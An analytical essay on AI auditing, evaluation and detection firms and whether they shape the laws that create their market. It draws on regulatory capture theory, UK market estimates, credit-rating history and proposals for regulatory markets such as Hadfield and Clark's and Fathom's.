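# How AI auditing, testing and detection firms influence the rules that create their market

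## What AI auditing and detection firms sell, and how rules create demand

AI assurance means checking a claim about an AI system against stated criteria and reporting the result to people who rely on it. The claim may be that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a chatbot will refuse to help someone grow a pathogen. Accountants, security consultants and start-ups all sell these checks. An overlapping group of firms sells software that detects AI-written essays, faked video, illegal images, weapons or under-age users.

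Laws and technical standards increasingly call for these products, and each new requirement brings the vendors income. The vendors also help shape the requirements, partly because few other people know how the testing works. Some critics see this as regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator is bent toward the interests of a private group. Others argue that governments cannot oversee AI without a commercial market of competent assessors, meaning vendors that examine systems made or used by someone else. Still others accept the need for assessors but first want them made independent of the companies they assess, which usually choose and pay them. Judging between these views requires knowing what the vendors sell and how legal requirements create demand for it.

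### The products and their buyers

An audit examines whether a system or a company meets stated requirements. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells one called Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), BSI assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended, and takes its methods for measuring bias from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027. The system's maker or user pays for the audit, hoping to reassure its customers and regulators. An audit can also cover a whole company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices.

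An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and may not end in a pass or fail. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for deceptive or manipulative behaviour. The customer is usually the developer, which can use the results to decide whether to release a model. Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Apollo's backers include Juniper Ventures, which invests only in AI assurance. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund.

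Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) reports that Gryphon Scientific did this work for OpenAI and Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before Deloitte bought the firm. Here the developer is both the buyer and the main user of the results, since it wants to find flaws before anyone else does. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) distinguishes two aims of red teaming. Searching for unforeseen harms requires a broad group of testers who are free to test as they choose, while checking a particular safeguard requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A law that requires "red teaming" without specifying which kind lets the buyer choose whichever is cheaper.

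Certification is an assessor's formal statement that requirements have been met. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 examination, which is an accountant's report on a company's controls over matters such as data security, with a certificate called AIUC-1. The certificate involves technical tests of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), repeated every quarter. Companies that sell agents buy the combined offering to reassure their business customers.

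Buyers of detection software get a tool and draw their own conclusions from its results. Turnitin sells universities a program that flags text an AI probably wrote. Lecturers rely on the flags, and the students whose essays are flagged had no part in the purchase. Thorn, an American non-profit that campaigns against child sexual abuse, sells online platforms software for finding images of abuse.

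The four largest accounting firms have all moved into AI assurance. Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing services in June 2025 (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*), and KPMG announced its own that September (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). Other firms in the market include Schellman, which comes from cybersecurity assessment, and the British start-ups Holistic AI, Mindgard and Advai.

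Product names are a poor guide to what a client receives. Bogen found people using "auditing", "evaluation", "red teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and proposes asking instead how independent the work is, based on who decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions it may ask and what it may publish. At the least independent level, a company examines itself. In the middle, a reasonably disinterested outsider verifies the company's claims. At the most independent level, the outsider has no limits on what it investigates or how it describes the findings. Few assessors have that freedom under the client-pays model, in which the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, because the two have normally agreed the scope beforehand.

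### Five ways a rule creates demand

Rules create demand most directly by requiring the product, and they can do so before anyone is able to supply it. Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers, and the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that the profession the statute describes does not exist. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest advanced models to carry out evaluations, reduce risks and keep adequate cybersecurity. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who want Britain to build an industry on such requirements, compare them to the emissions standards that drew investment into climate technology.

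A rule can also leave the product voluntary and reward buyers with legal protection. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed to exempt developers from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. Developers would then have had reason to pay for review, up to roughly the amount they expected to save in court. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, a commentary by a company that insures AI risks, reports doubt about whether a blanket exemption divides the risk fairly between developers and the public while the science of testing is still weak.

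Governments buy a lot of software, and a condition in a public contract affects every company that wants to bid. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out plans for a free self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. The department hoped to build the tool into procurement policy so that private firms would take up assurance. Assurance firms earn nothing from the tool, but a bidder that scores badly on it has a reason to hire one. Grants create demand in a similar way if, for example, a school may spend the money only on weapon detection.

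Rules can also create demand less visibly, by citing a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, records and responsibilities by which an organisation governs its use of AI. A company can follow the standard without outside help, but showing a customer or a court that it has done so is quicker and easier with a certificate. A rule that cites the standard without mentioning certification may therefore still increase demand for certificates. In September 2025, UKAS, which officially recognises British certification bodies as competent and impartial, was running an accreditation pilot for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

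Finally, a rule may restrict who can supply the product. Several American laws and bills do this through independent verification organizations, which are assessors that a government designates or licenses. Such a restriction directs work to the vendors that qualify, probably lets them charge more, and creates a second trade in training and accreditation, but it does not by itself raise the number of audits. The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies committed to outside assessment, contains no such restriction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap and asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance and would presumably qualify, but her argument does not depend on that. Without a definition, two developers could meet the same commitment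 with assessments of very different rigour.

### What providers told British regulators

Some companies buy AI assurance even when no rule requires it. They want to avoid the embarrassment of a failed system and to show investors that they have reduced the risk of one, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. DSIT's economic analysis likewise suggested that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputation.

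The best evidence on how much rules add to demand comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which Britain's communications, competition, data protection and financial regulators coordinate. Its members interviewed assurance providers and published the findings in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Many providers named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying, but they saw foreign law becoming a more important one, above all the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias in hiring software. They were prioritising services for those laws and were not yet ready to offer any for Britain's own online safety and digital markets rules.

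The providers the DRCF interviewed widely believed that regulators could help drive demand by developing standards and making clear that they expected firms to take assurance seriously. Many also warned that assurance could become a box-ticking exercise if standards had no enforceable regulation behind them, and that enforcers would have no baseline if legislation came without standards. The providers are well informed, but one would also expect sellers to tell a regulator this. The DRCF does not give the number of interviews, and it talked to providers rather than their customers, so the findings show where providers expected demand to come from but not how large the effect was.

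A year later, the big accounting firms also expected regulation to create demand. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* lists clients' wish to demonstrate regulatory compliance among the firms' reasons for entering the market. But in ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI, who called the EU Act the "main game in town", thought that more assurers were still working out what to do than were doing it. He added that companies could still get insurance without assurance, so insurers, like legislators, were not yet creating demand for it.

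According to the DRCF interviews, many providers offer to help fix the weaknesses they find, and the larger ones generally take an involved role in doing so. A rule that requires an audit can therefore generate consulting fees as well. It can also leave assessors reviewing controls they helped design, and Desai writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny in that situation.

### Routes of influence

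Vendors have several ways to reach the people who write rules. The most direct is to sponsor a bill. In California, an outside group can do this by bringing a legislator the idea, often with draft text, and then organising support. Vendors can also testify at hearings, which come later in the process. Testimony matters most where legislators have small staffs and no other source of information on how a product performs.

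Officials also ask for advice, through written consultations and by invitation. The British government drew on a roundtable with assurance providers about auditors' skills when it prepared its 2025 roadmap. The trade body techUK now leads the industry advisory group of the consortium that the roadmap promised, according to its announcement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Standards committees attract less public attention. Employers mostly pay for their members' time, which favours organisations that expect a return, and a body such as BSI both publishes standards and sells audits that use them. Vendors can also second staff to a government department or hire from one, which leaves the least public record.

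None of this proves that a vendor changed a rule. An invitation to a roundtable shows that the vendor had access. To show that it influenced the text, someone would have to compare drafts or find the vendor's wording in the law.

Firms can also influence the rules by supplying statistics. Detection firms' statistics usually describe a problem, such as the number of deepfakes in circulation. In assurance, the statistics have more often described an opportunity, and ministers have repeated them.

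### How large the market is

The main British figures come from an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which DSIT commissioned and published in November 2024. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on bought-in goods and services, so it is smaller than their sales, but ICAEW, a British accountants' body, reported the £1.01 billion as revenue.

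Independent assessors make up a modest part of this total. AI developers were the largest group, with 225 firms. Another 182 were diversified businesses, 33 were users of AI that did the work in-house, and only 84 specialised in assurance. Those specialists accounted for £0.36 billion. The study left out non-profits and universities because they do not provide commercial services. It counted advice and training as well as technical testing, so the total includes both companies that write AI policies for clients and companies that try to break clients' models. An earlier government study found 17 specialists, compared with 84 in 2024. DSIT reads this as rapid growth, though some of the rise may come from a different way of counting.

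Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The figure assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, some 18 per cent a year. Young industries start from a small base and often fail to sustain their early pace, although growing use of AI could offset that. Frontier says the market could reach this size even if many present barriers persist, but DSIT's minister presented the same number as what might follow "if action is taken". The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, described the market as "set to grow six-fold".

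Ten months later, the government's 2025 roadmap nearly tripled the projection, to "over £18.8 billion" by 2035 if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30 per cent a year. A statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), changed "over" to "as much as", which made £18.8 billion a maximum instead of a minimum. By comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the country's entire AI sector at £11.8 billion. That sector had tripled in two years, so the projection is not impossible, but it comes from a department that says it aims to maximise the growth of this market and describes the quality of the goods and services sold there as "currently unclear".

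Forecasts from investors need more caution. Juniper Ventures, whose returns depend on the growth of AI assurance, has projected that the world market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would require sales to more than double every year. In 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who work at a think tank and not for a vendor, used this projection in their case for mandatory standards. They estimated that Britain might take $24 billion of the market and recommended a three-year path to making standards mandatory, partly because they expected compliance to drive demand.

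Juniper's very broad definition includes audits, security hardware, tools for marking AI-made content, and research on aligning AI with its developers' goals. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers and suppliers, covers only the market for securing AI systems, which it expects to reach $7.7 billion in 2028. If that market kept growing by 60 per cent a year, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030, and Juniper's other categories would have to supply the remaining $250 billion or so.

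## The view that vendors shape rules to enlarge their own market

Even a fraction of that growth would give vendors a reason to seek rules that require their products. The argument that they do so at the public's expense rests mainly on theories that economists, lawyers and sociologists developed for other industries, such as trucking, liquor and bonds.

### Rules that an industry wants

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". An industry can obtain the use of the state's coercive power in return for votes and money.

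An industry may want the government to give it cash, limit new competitors, help products that complement its own, hinder substitutes, or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would prefer limits on competitors to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would share it. A requirement for AI audits would likewise attract new firms, unless the rule also limited who could do the work or the skills took years to learn.

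Stigler argued that voters allow this because each loses too little to bother learning about the rule, while each firm gains enough to campaign for it. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Concern about road damage would not explain why Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

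Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. Larger and more urban occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, but more than half the statistical estimates were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the argument from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule may improve health or safety and still favour established firms. Drug approval does both, because large companies can better afford it. The milder version seems the better guide to AI assurance, since an audit rule could reduce harm and also benefit existing auditors.

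Stigler's theory also gives a reason to doubt that some assessors would get the rules they want. He expected a small occupation to struggle to win a licensing law if it served a single industry with few employers, because those employers could organise against it. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population. Assessors of the most advanced AI models sell to a handful of very rich developers. A detection firm that sells to thousands of schools faces much weaker opposition, because no school loses enough to fight the rule. On this theory, detection firms should do better in legislatures, unless an audit rule gives developers something they want, such as protection from lawsuits.

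Legislators rarely hear arguments based on commercial interest. Bruce Yandle, executive director of America's Federal Trade Commission in the early 1980s, had found in an earlier government job that companies sometimes feared the repeal of costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how commercial interest can combine with a moral cause, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer.

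The two groups need not cooperate, and neither has to lie. Parents who want children kept off adult websites and firms that sell age checks can support the same bill for different reasons. In AI, one organisation can also fill both roles, as does Thorn, a campaigning non-profit that sells detection software. Yandle's theory helps explain how a rule gains support, but a rule that bootleggers like may still reduce drinking. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

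### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argues that from the mid-1970s the agencies prospered even as their ratings became less and less informative to investors, because they had begun to sell "regulatory licenses". Once rules depended on ratings, a good rating brought legal advantages to a bond's issuer and buyers, whether or not it was accurate.

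The process began in 1931, when the official who supervised America's national banks let them value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price. Banks had to write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. In 1936 the same office barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating agencies' manuals to identify such bonds. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not qualify, and issuers now had a reason to get a rating before they sold a bond. In the 1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it recognised. This recognition became a barrier to new agencies, as the economist Lawrence White told the US Senate after the financial crisis. Only three agencies had it by the end of 2000.

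Partnoy thinks the argument applies to any assessor that a government approves, and he illustrates it with an imaginary company that grades meat. When buyers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate to keep their trust. If the government then allows only grade A meat to be sold, and only approved companies to award the grade, the company can pass meat full of fat and filler and sellers will keep paying, as long as it keeps its approval. An AI assessor on an official list could likewise keep its customers with undemanding tests.

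Legal recognition can turn out better than this. Insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical appliances and other products, and by the early 1920s consumers relied on its labels, although no law required the labels. American workplace safety rules later named it as an approved tester, then allowed others to qualify. By 1993 there were ten recognised laboratories.

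The history of credit ratings also does not show that the agencies lobbied for the rules. In 1995 a Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, warned regulators that their use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the business. Partnoy found it odd that a leading agency would attack rules that he thought protected it, and suggested that Moody's may have expected to do well without them. His case is poor evidence that vendors bring about legal requirements, though it is good evidence that such requirements can spoil a product.

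### Compliance routines that become the law

Vendors can also affect what a law means after legislators have passed it. American employment law banned discrimination but left employers to work out much of what they had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, training and complaint procedures. As these became common, judges came to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether the measures worked.

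The legal scholar Ari Waldman saw the same process in privacy law, where vendors played a larger part. Companies buy software that promises to handle their legal duties, and the vendor's engineers decide what a broad duty means in practice when they turn it into steps a program can carry out. Software can easily keep a record of the personal data a company holds, but whether the company should have collected the data is a matter of judgement and tends to be left out. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman warned that courts and regulators were accepting audits, training and paperwork in place of protection. A certificate for an AI management system could serve the same purpose if courts accept it as proof of reasonable care.

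*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other areas. Power observed that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of its work, because controls leave records, and that organisations then reorganise themselves to be easier to audit. When auditors miss a scandal, the usual response is to demand more or better auditing, so vendors in such a market can benefit from audit failures even without lobbying.

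### Why measurable products win without bad faith

Officials have their own reasons to prefer products they can count. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise the burdens on themselves, including the risk of making a mistake and the work of enforcement. Simple, uniform rules reduce both. An official can enforce an annual bias audit requirement by asking for the report, but finding out whether hiring software treats applicants fairly takes an investigation.

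One of Yandle's examples shows how this can backfire. The United States required cars to have catalytic converters to cut pollution, but the converters work only with unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers used it and ruined their converters, though an inspector could still have confirmed that every car had one. According to Yandle, those cars polluted more than they would have if the makers had slightly modified the engines instead.

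Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, give the general argument in mathematical form. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do two tasks but can measure only one. The agent will do some work on both without a bonus. If the principal then pays for the measured task, the agent does more of it and may take the time from the other. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

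a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the extent to which work on one makes the other harder. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the random error in the measurement is σ². More of either lowers the best bonus rate. The numerator matters most here, and it is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the tasks compete strongly for the agent's time, the best bonus rate can be zero, even when the measurement is very good. The model can therefore explain why many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay by results.

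In AI policy, the public is the principal and the company that makes or uses the system is the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has 100 hours of safety staff time each week. It can spend them on testing, or on fixing flaws and monitoring the product in use. The law can measure only the testing. T hours of testing reduce risk by 3√T points, and F hours of fixing and monitoring reduce it by 4√F points, so each extra hour of either activity reduces risk by less than the one before.

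| Hours of testing | Hours of fixing and monitoring | Risk reduction from testing | Risk reduction from fixing and monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 64 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 84 | 16 | 27.5 | 16 | 43.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The top row is the best the company can do with 100 hours. If a law rewards testing, perhaps by protecting companies that test heavily from lawsuits, the company moves down the table. The regulator sees more testing, and the tests do reduce risk, but the total reduction falls from 50 to as little as 30. The vendor that sells the tests may sincerely believe it is making the product safer, and can produce figures to support that.

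The result depends on the company moving staff instead of hiring more. If it kept 64 hours for fixing and monitoring and paid for 28 extra hours of testing, total risk reduction would rise to 56. A company that had previously done nothing would improve from zero to 18 if a law made it do 36 hours of testing. Staff may also learn from tests what to fix, in which case more testing makes fixing more productive. The argument is therefore strongest against rules for companies that already take safety seriously and have few people to work on it. Giving the two tasks to different people would help. Using an outside assessor partly does this, but under the client-pays model the assessor's fee may still come out of the company's safety budget.

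### What the view predicts

If vendors shape rules to enlarge their market, the text of the rules should show it. The rules would specify a product, such as an annual audit or a weapon detector, instead of setting a limit on harm and letting companies decide how to meet it. They would restrict who may supply the product, as California's SB 813, sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, would have done by relying on panels designated by the state. They would count outputs, such as audits completed or images flagged, instead of injuries or unfair rejections. Vendors would also resist rules that reduced their income, as accounting firms did when they fought limits on the consulting they could sell to audit clients.

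Much of this could happen without any lobbying. A regulator with a small staff might name a product and count outputs because that is easier to enforce, and a legislature might restrict supply to keep out incompetent assessors. Stronger evidence for the view would be a rule that specifies features only one vendor's product has, a rule that admits existing firms without testing their competence, or a vendor opposing a study of whether its product works. The view would be weaker if vendors supported rules that let competitors in easily or made vendors publish potentially embarrassing results.

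### The case that developers matter more

Many people who worry about capture in AI policy have developers in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. Assessors and detection firms often know more than the officials they advise, but the largest technology companies hold the concentrated resources.

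For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024. They counted influence as capture only if it led to policy against the public interest. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said industry sets the agenda, for example by steering attention towards some risks and away from others. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but they feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of rules to limit competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

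Vendors and developers often want opposite things, and a vendor cannot sell compliance with a rule that developers have blocked. If developers usually win, the danger is that rules will require too little assurance, and vendors who lobby for more may usefully offset developers' influence.

The interviews, however, provide little evidence of how much influence vendors have. Wei and colleagues list eight types of company or group that interviewees named as influencing policy, including developers, cloud companies and venture capital firms, but not assessors or detection firms. But the researchers asked about general-purpose AI, which leaves out most detection software, and they sorted every company mentioned into one of the eight types, so an occasional mention of an assessor might not show. They also held the interviews before most of the current audit laws existed. Auditors do appear in the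 study as possible victims of capture. Interviewees worried that assessors were not independent enough of developers, and one noted that the two groups attend the same policy events.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most frequent involved shaping public debate, evading or stretching existing law, and directly influencing policy.

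Birhane and colleagues' counts depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from their own collection of articles about capture, but in only 3 per cent of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. The mechanisms were also hard to identify. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanism until they discussed it. The researchers state that their results do not show whether any of these activities changed a rule.

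The study was unlikely to include vendors because it focused on the handful of companies that build and widely deploy large AI systems. It kept Reuters articles only if their titles contained certain words, such as "OpenAI", "Google", "policy" or "antitrust", and searched three periods around international AI summits, the last of which ended in March 2025. It would almost certainly have missed a local report about a detection firm and a school safety bill. Several of the mechanisms could still apply to vendors, especially setting standards through industry consortia and promoting a technology without evidence that it works. However, Birhane and colleagues treat independent audits as a remedy for capture.

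The two studies make it plausible that developers have more influence than vendors over AI policy as a whole, but neither examined who chose the wording of an audit requirement or the list of approved suppliers. Developers may care most about whether a strict rule exists at all, and leave these details to the vendors who know the subject. A developer that expects some rule to pass may also prefer paying for an audit to having limits on what it can build, in which case it and the vendor will want much the same text.

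## The view that oversight needs a commercial market of assessors

Some academics, campaigners and officials want the law to create work for assessors, even though they would not earn money from it themselves. They think that governments cannot write or enforce technical rules for AI fast enough, and that developers should not be left to check themselves. They see the income this brings assessors as a benefit, because it pays people to develop better ways of checking AI.

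### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and is now at its rival Anthropic, proposed the most developed version of this view. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, distinguished it from self-regulation because the government would decide what regulation must achieve and private organisations would compete to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe two problems they want to solve together. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into workable requirements, while industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide, for example, how much risk the public should bear.

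Self-driving cars show how the design would work. The government first sets an outcome, which may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Companies and non-profits then apply for licences to act as private regulators, and must show that their methods will achieve the outcome. Every car maker must contract with a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. Each regulator decides how to supervise its clients. It might collect driving data from the cars and use machine learning to find behaviour that raises the risk of a crash. The government could also authorise it to fine clients. The government checks the accident rates of each regulator's clients, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator with poor results.

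A car maker would presumably prefer a cheap and undemanding regulator. Hadfield and Clark propose fixing the standard in the licence, so that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much risk they tolerate. A regulator that relaxes its checks to win clients should fail the government's audit. The threat of failing will deter a regulator only if the chance that the government notices, multiplied by the value of the licence, exceeds what the regulator would earn by being lenient.

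The government must also be able to carry out the threat. If two regulators served the whole industry, closing one would leave perhaps half the car makers without a regulator. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easy, and they expect rivals to expose cheats. But easy switching also helps a car maker leave a strict regulator for a relaxed one, so the design depends mostly on the government's audits. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes the government can make every AI company use a regulator. It leaves open whether start-ups that regulate AI companies could avoid being bought by those companies.

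Unlike crashes, some of the harms that worry governments most have never happened, so regulators have no incidents to count. Hadfield and Clark also apply their design to the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A group of experts would license companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists produce certain toxins, and would define high confidence. Because the group could not wait for attacks to reveal which companies had been lenient, it would have to judge their methods, as a conventional regulator does, and its members would need to be about as skilled as the red teamers. Hadfield and Clark expect more specific measures to emerge with experience, but for rare catastrophes their distinction between setting outcomes and prescribing methods largely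 disappears. They also concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators.

### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, promotes a similar design without the compulsory purchase. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations compete to check AI systems against them, and developers opt in. Developers that pass get a signal that customers can trust, and "legal clarity". Legal clarity might mean protection from lawsuits or something weaker. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

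Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, so it is not simply a vendor looking for customers, but some of its allies are vendors. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists both Fathom and AIUC, which sells AI certificates and insurance, among the funders of AVERI, an institute that calls for independent audits of leading developers. This resembles Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers, in which moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit support the same regulation, though here both groups support the cause openly.

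Under Hadfield and Clark's design, a developer that dislikes a strict regulator can only move to another licensed one. Fathom's design makes verification voluntary, so a developer can switch verifiers or use none, and it need not apply if it expects to fail. The reward for verification has to be large enough to attract developers, but the more legal protection it includes, the more the public loses if a verifier is wrong. SB 813, as enacted in September 2026, lets organisations seek a state designation as verifiers but does not require any developer to hire one.

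Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give a reason why companies might pay for assurance anyway. They calculate the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank expects a lending system to earn £10 million, with a standard deviation of £6 million, and that λ is 1. The system is worth £4 million to the bank. If an audit reduced the standard deviation to £3 million, the value would rise to £7 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to £3 million for the audit.

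Tomei and colleagues point out that the expected return in the formula is the investor's own, and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. Otherwise, the market would neglect that harm. The bank will pay to learn whether the system will lose money, but perhaps not whether it unfairly rejects applicants who would never have sued. Tomei and colleagues recommend audits, insurance, purchasing rules and investors' checks alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They treat regulatory markets as one structure that could contain these measures.

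Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop where Hadfield gave the keynote. Panellists said that industry did not yet want independent assurance strongly enough, and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest in it.

### Britain's plan for a profession

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government planned to improve private AI assurance without requiring companies to buy it or providers to hold a licence. Its reasons were largely economic. It expected trustworthy assurance to make businesses more confident about adopting AI, and it wanted Britain to lead the world in selling assurance services.

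The government considered three ways to raise quality, none of them a public inspectorate. It could support certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It thought the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client, and a certificate might imply an agreement about methods that does not exist. Accreditation depends on technical standards, and there are still few of them.

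An assurance profession can start without a regulated professional body, which the government considered premature. That is reasonable while experts disagree about what good assurance is. The government instead asked a consortium to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assurance requires, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients. Certification or registration of individuals could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. In the meantime, buyers have to judge quality for themselves, which the government admitted is difficult even for existing certificates.

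### What practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Two months before the roadmap, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil rights group, published *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of whether to make AI assurance a profession. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025, including auditors, model evaluators, standards experts and staff of organisations that train or certify practitioners. Those who agreed to be named included the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, which both certify AI auditors, and the head of policy at METR, which evaluates advanced models.

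The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance takes technical, legal and risk management skills, and that a team is more likely than one person to have them all. They agreed most strongly on the need for common standards, but disagreed about who should write them. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead, and many said the same about certifying practitioners. They may have been right about their expertise, but whoever writes the standard or issues the certificate also gains income and some authority over competitors. Their belief in their own competence can therefore be sincere and still coincide with a commercial interest.

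Most interviewees wanted a government or national accreditation scheme to support certification. Groves and colleagues warned that without such a trusted body, the industry risked capture by organisations that might not act in its interests. One interviewee feared that legislation could also lead to capture. The audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, were so complicated that the interviewee wondered whether legislators were trying to "hand off a market to the Big 4".

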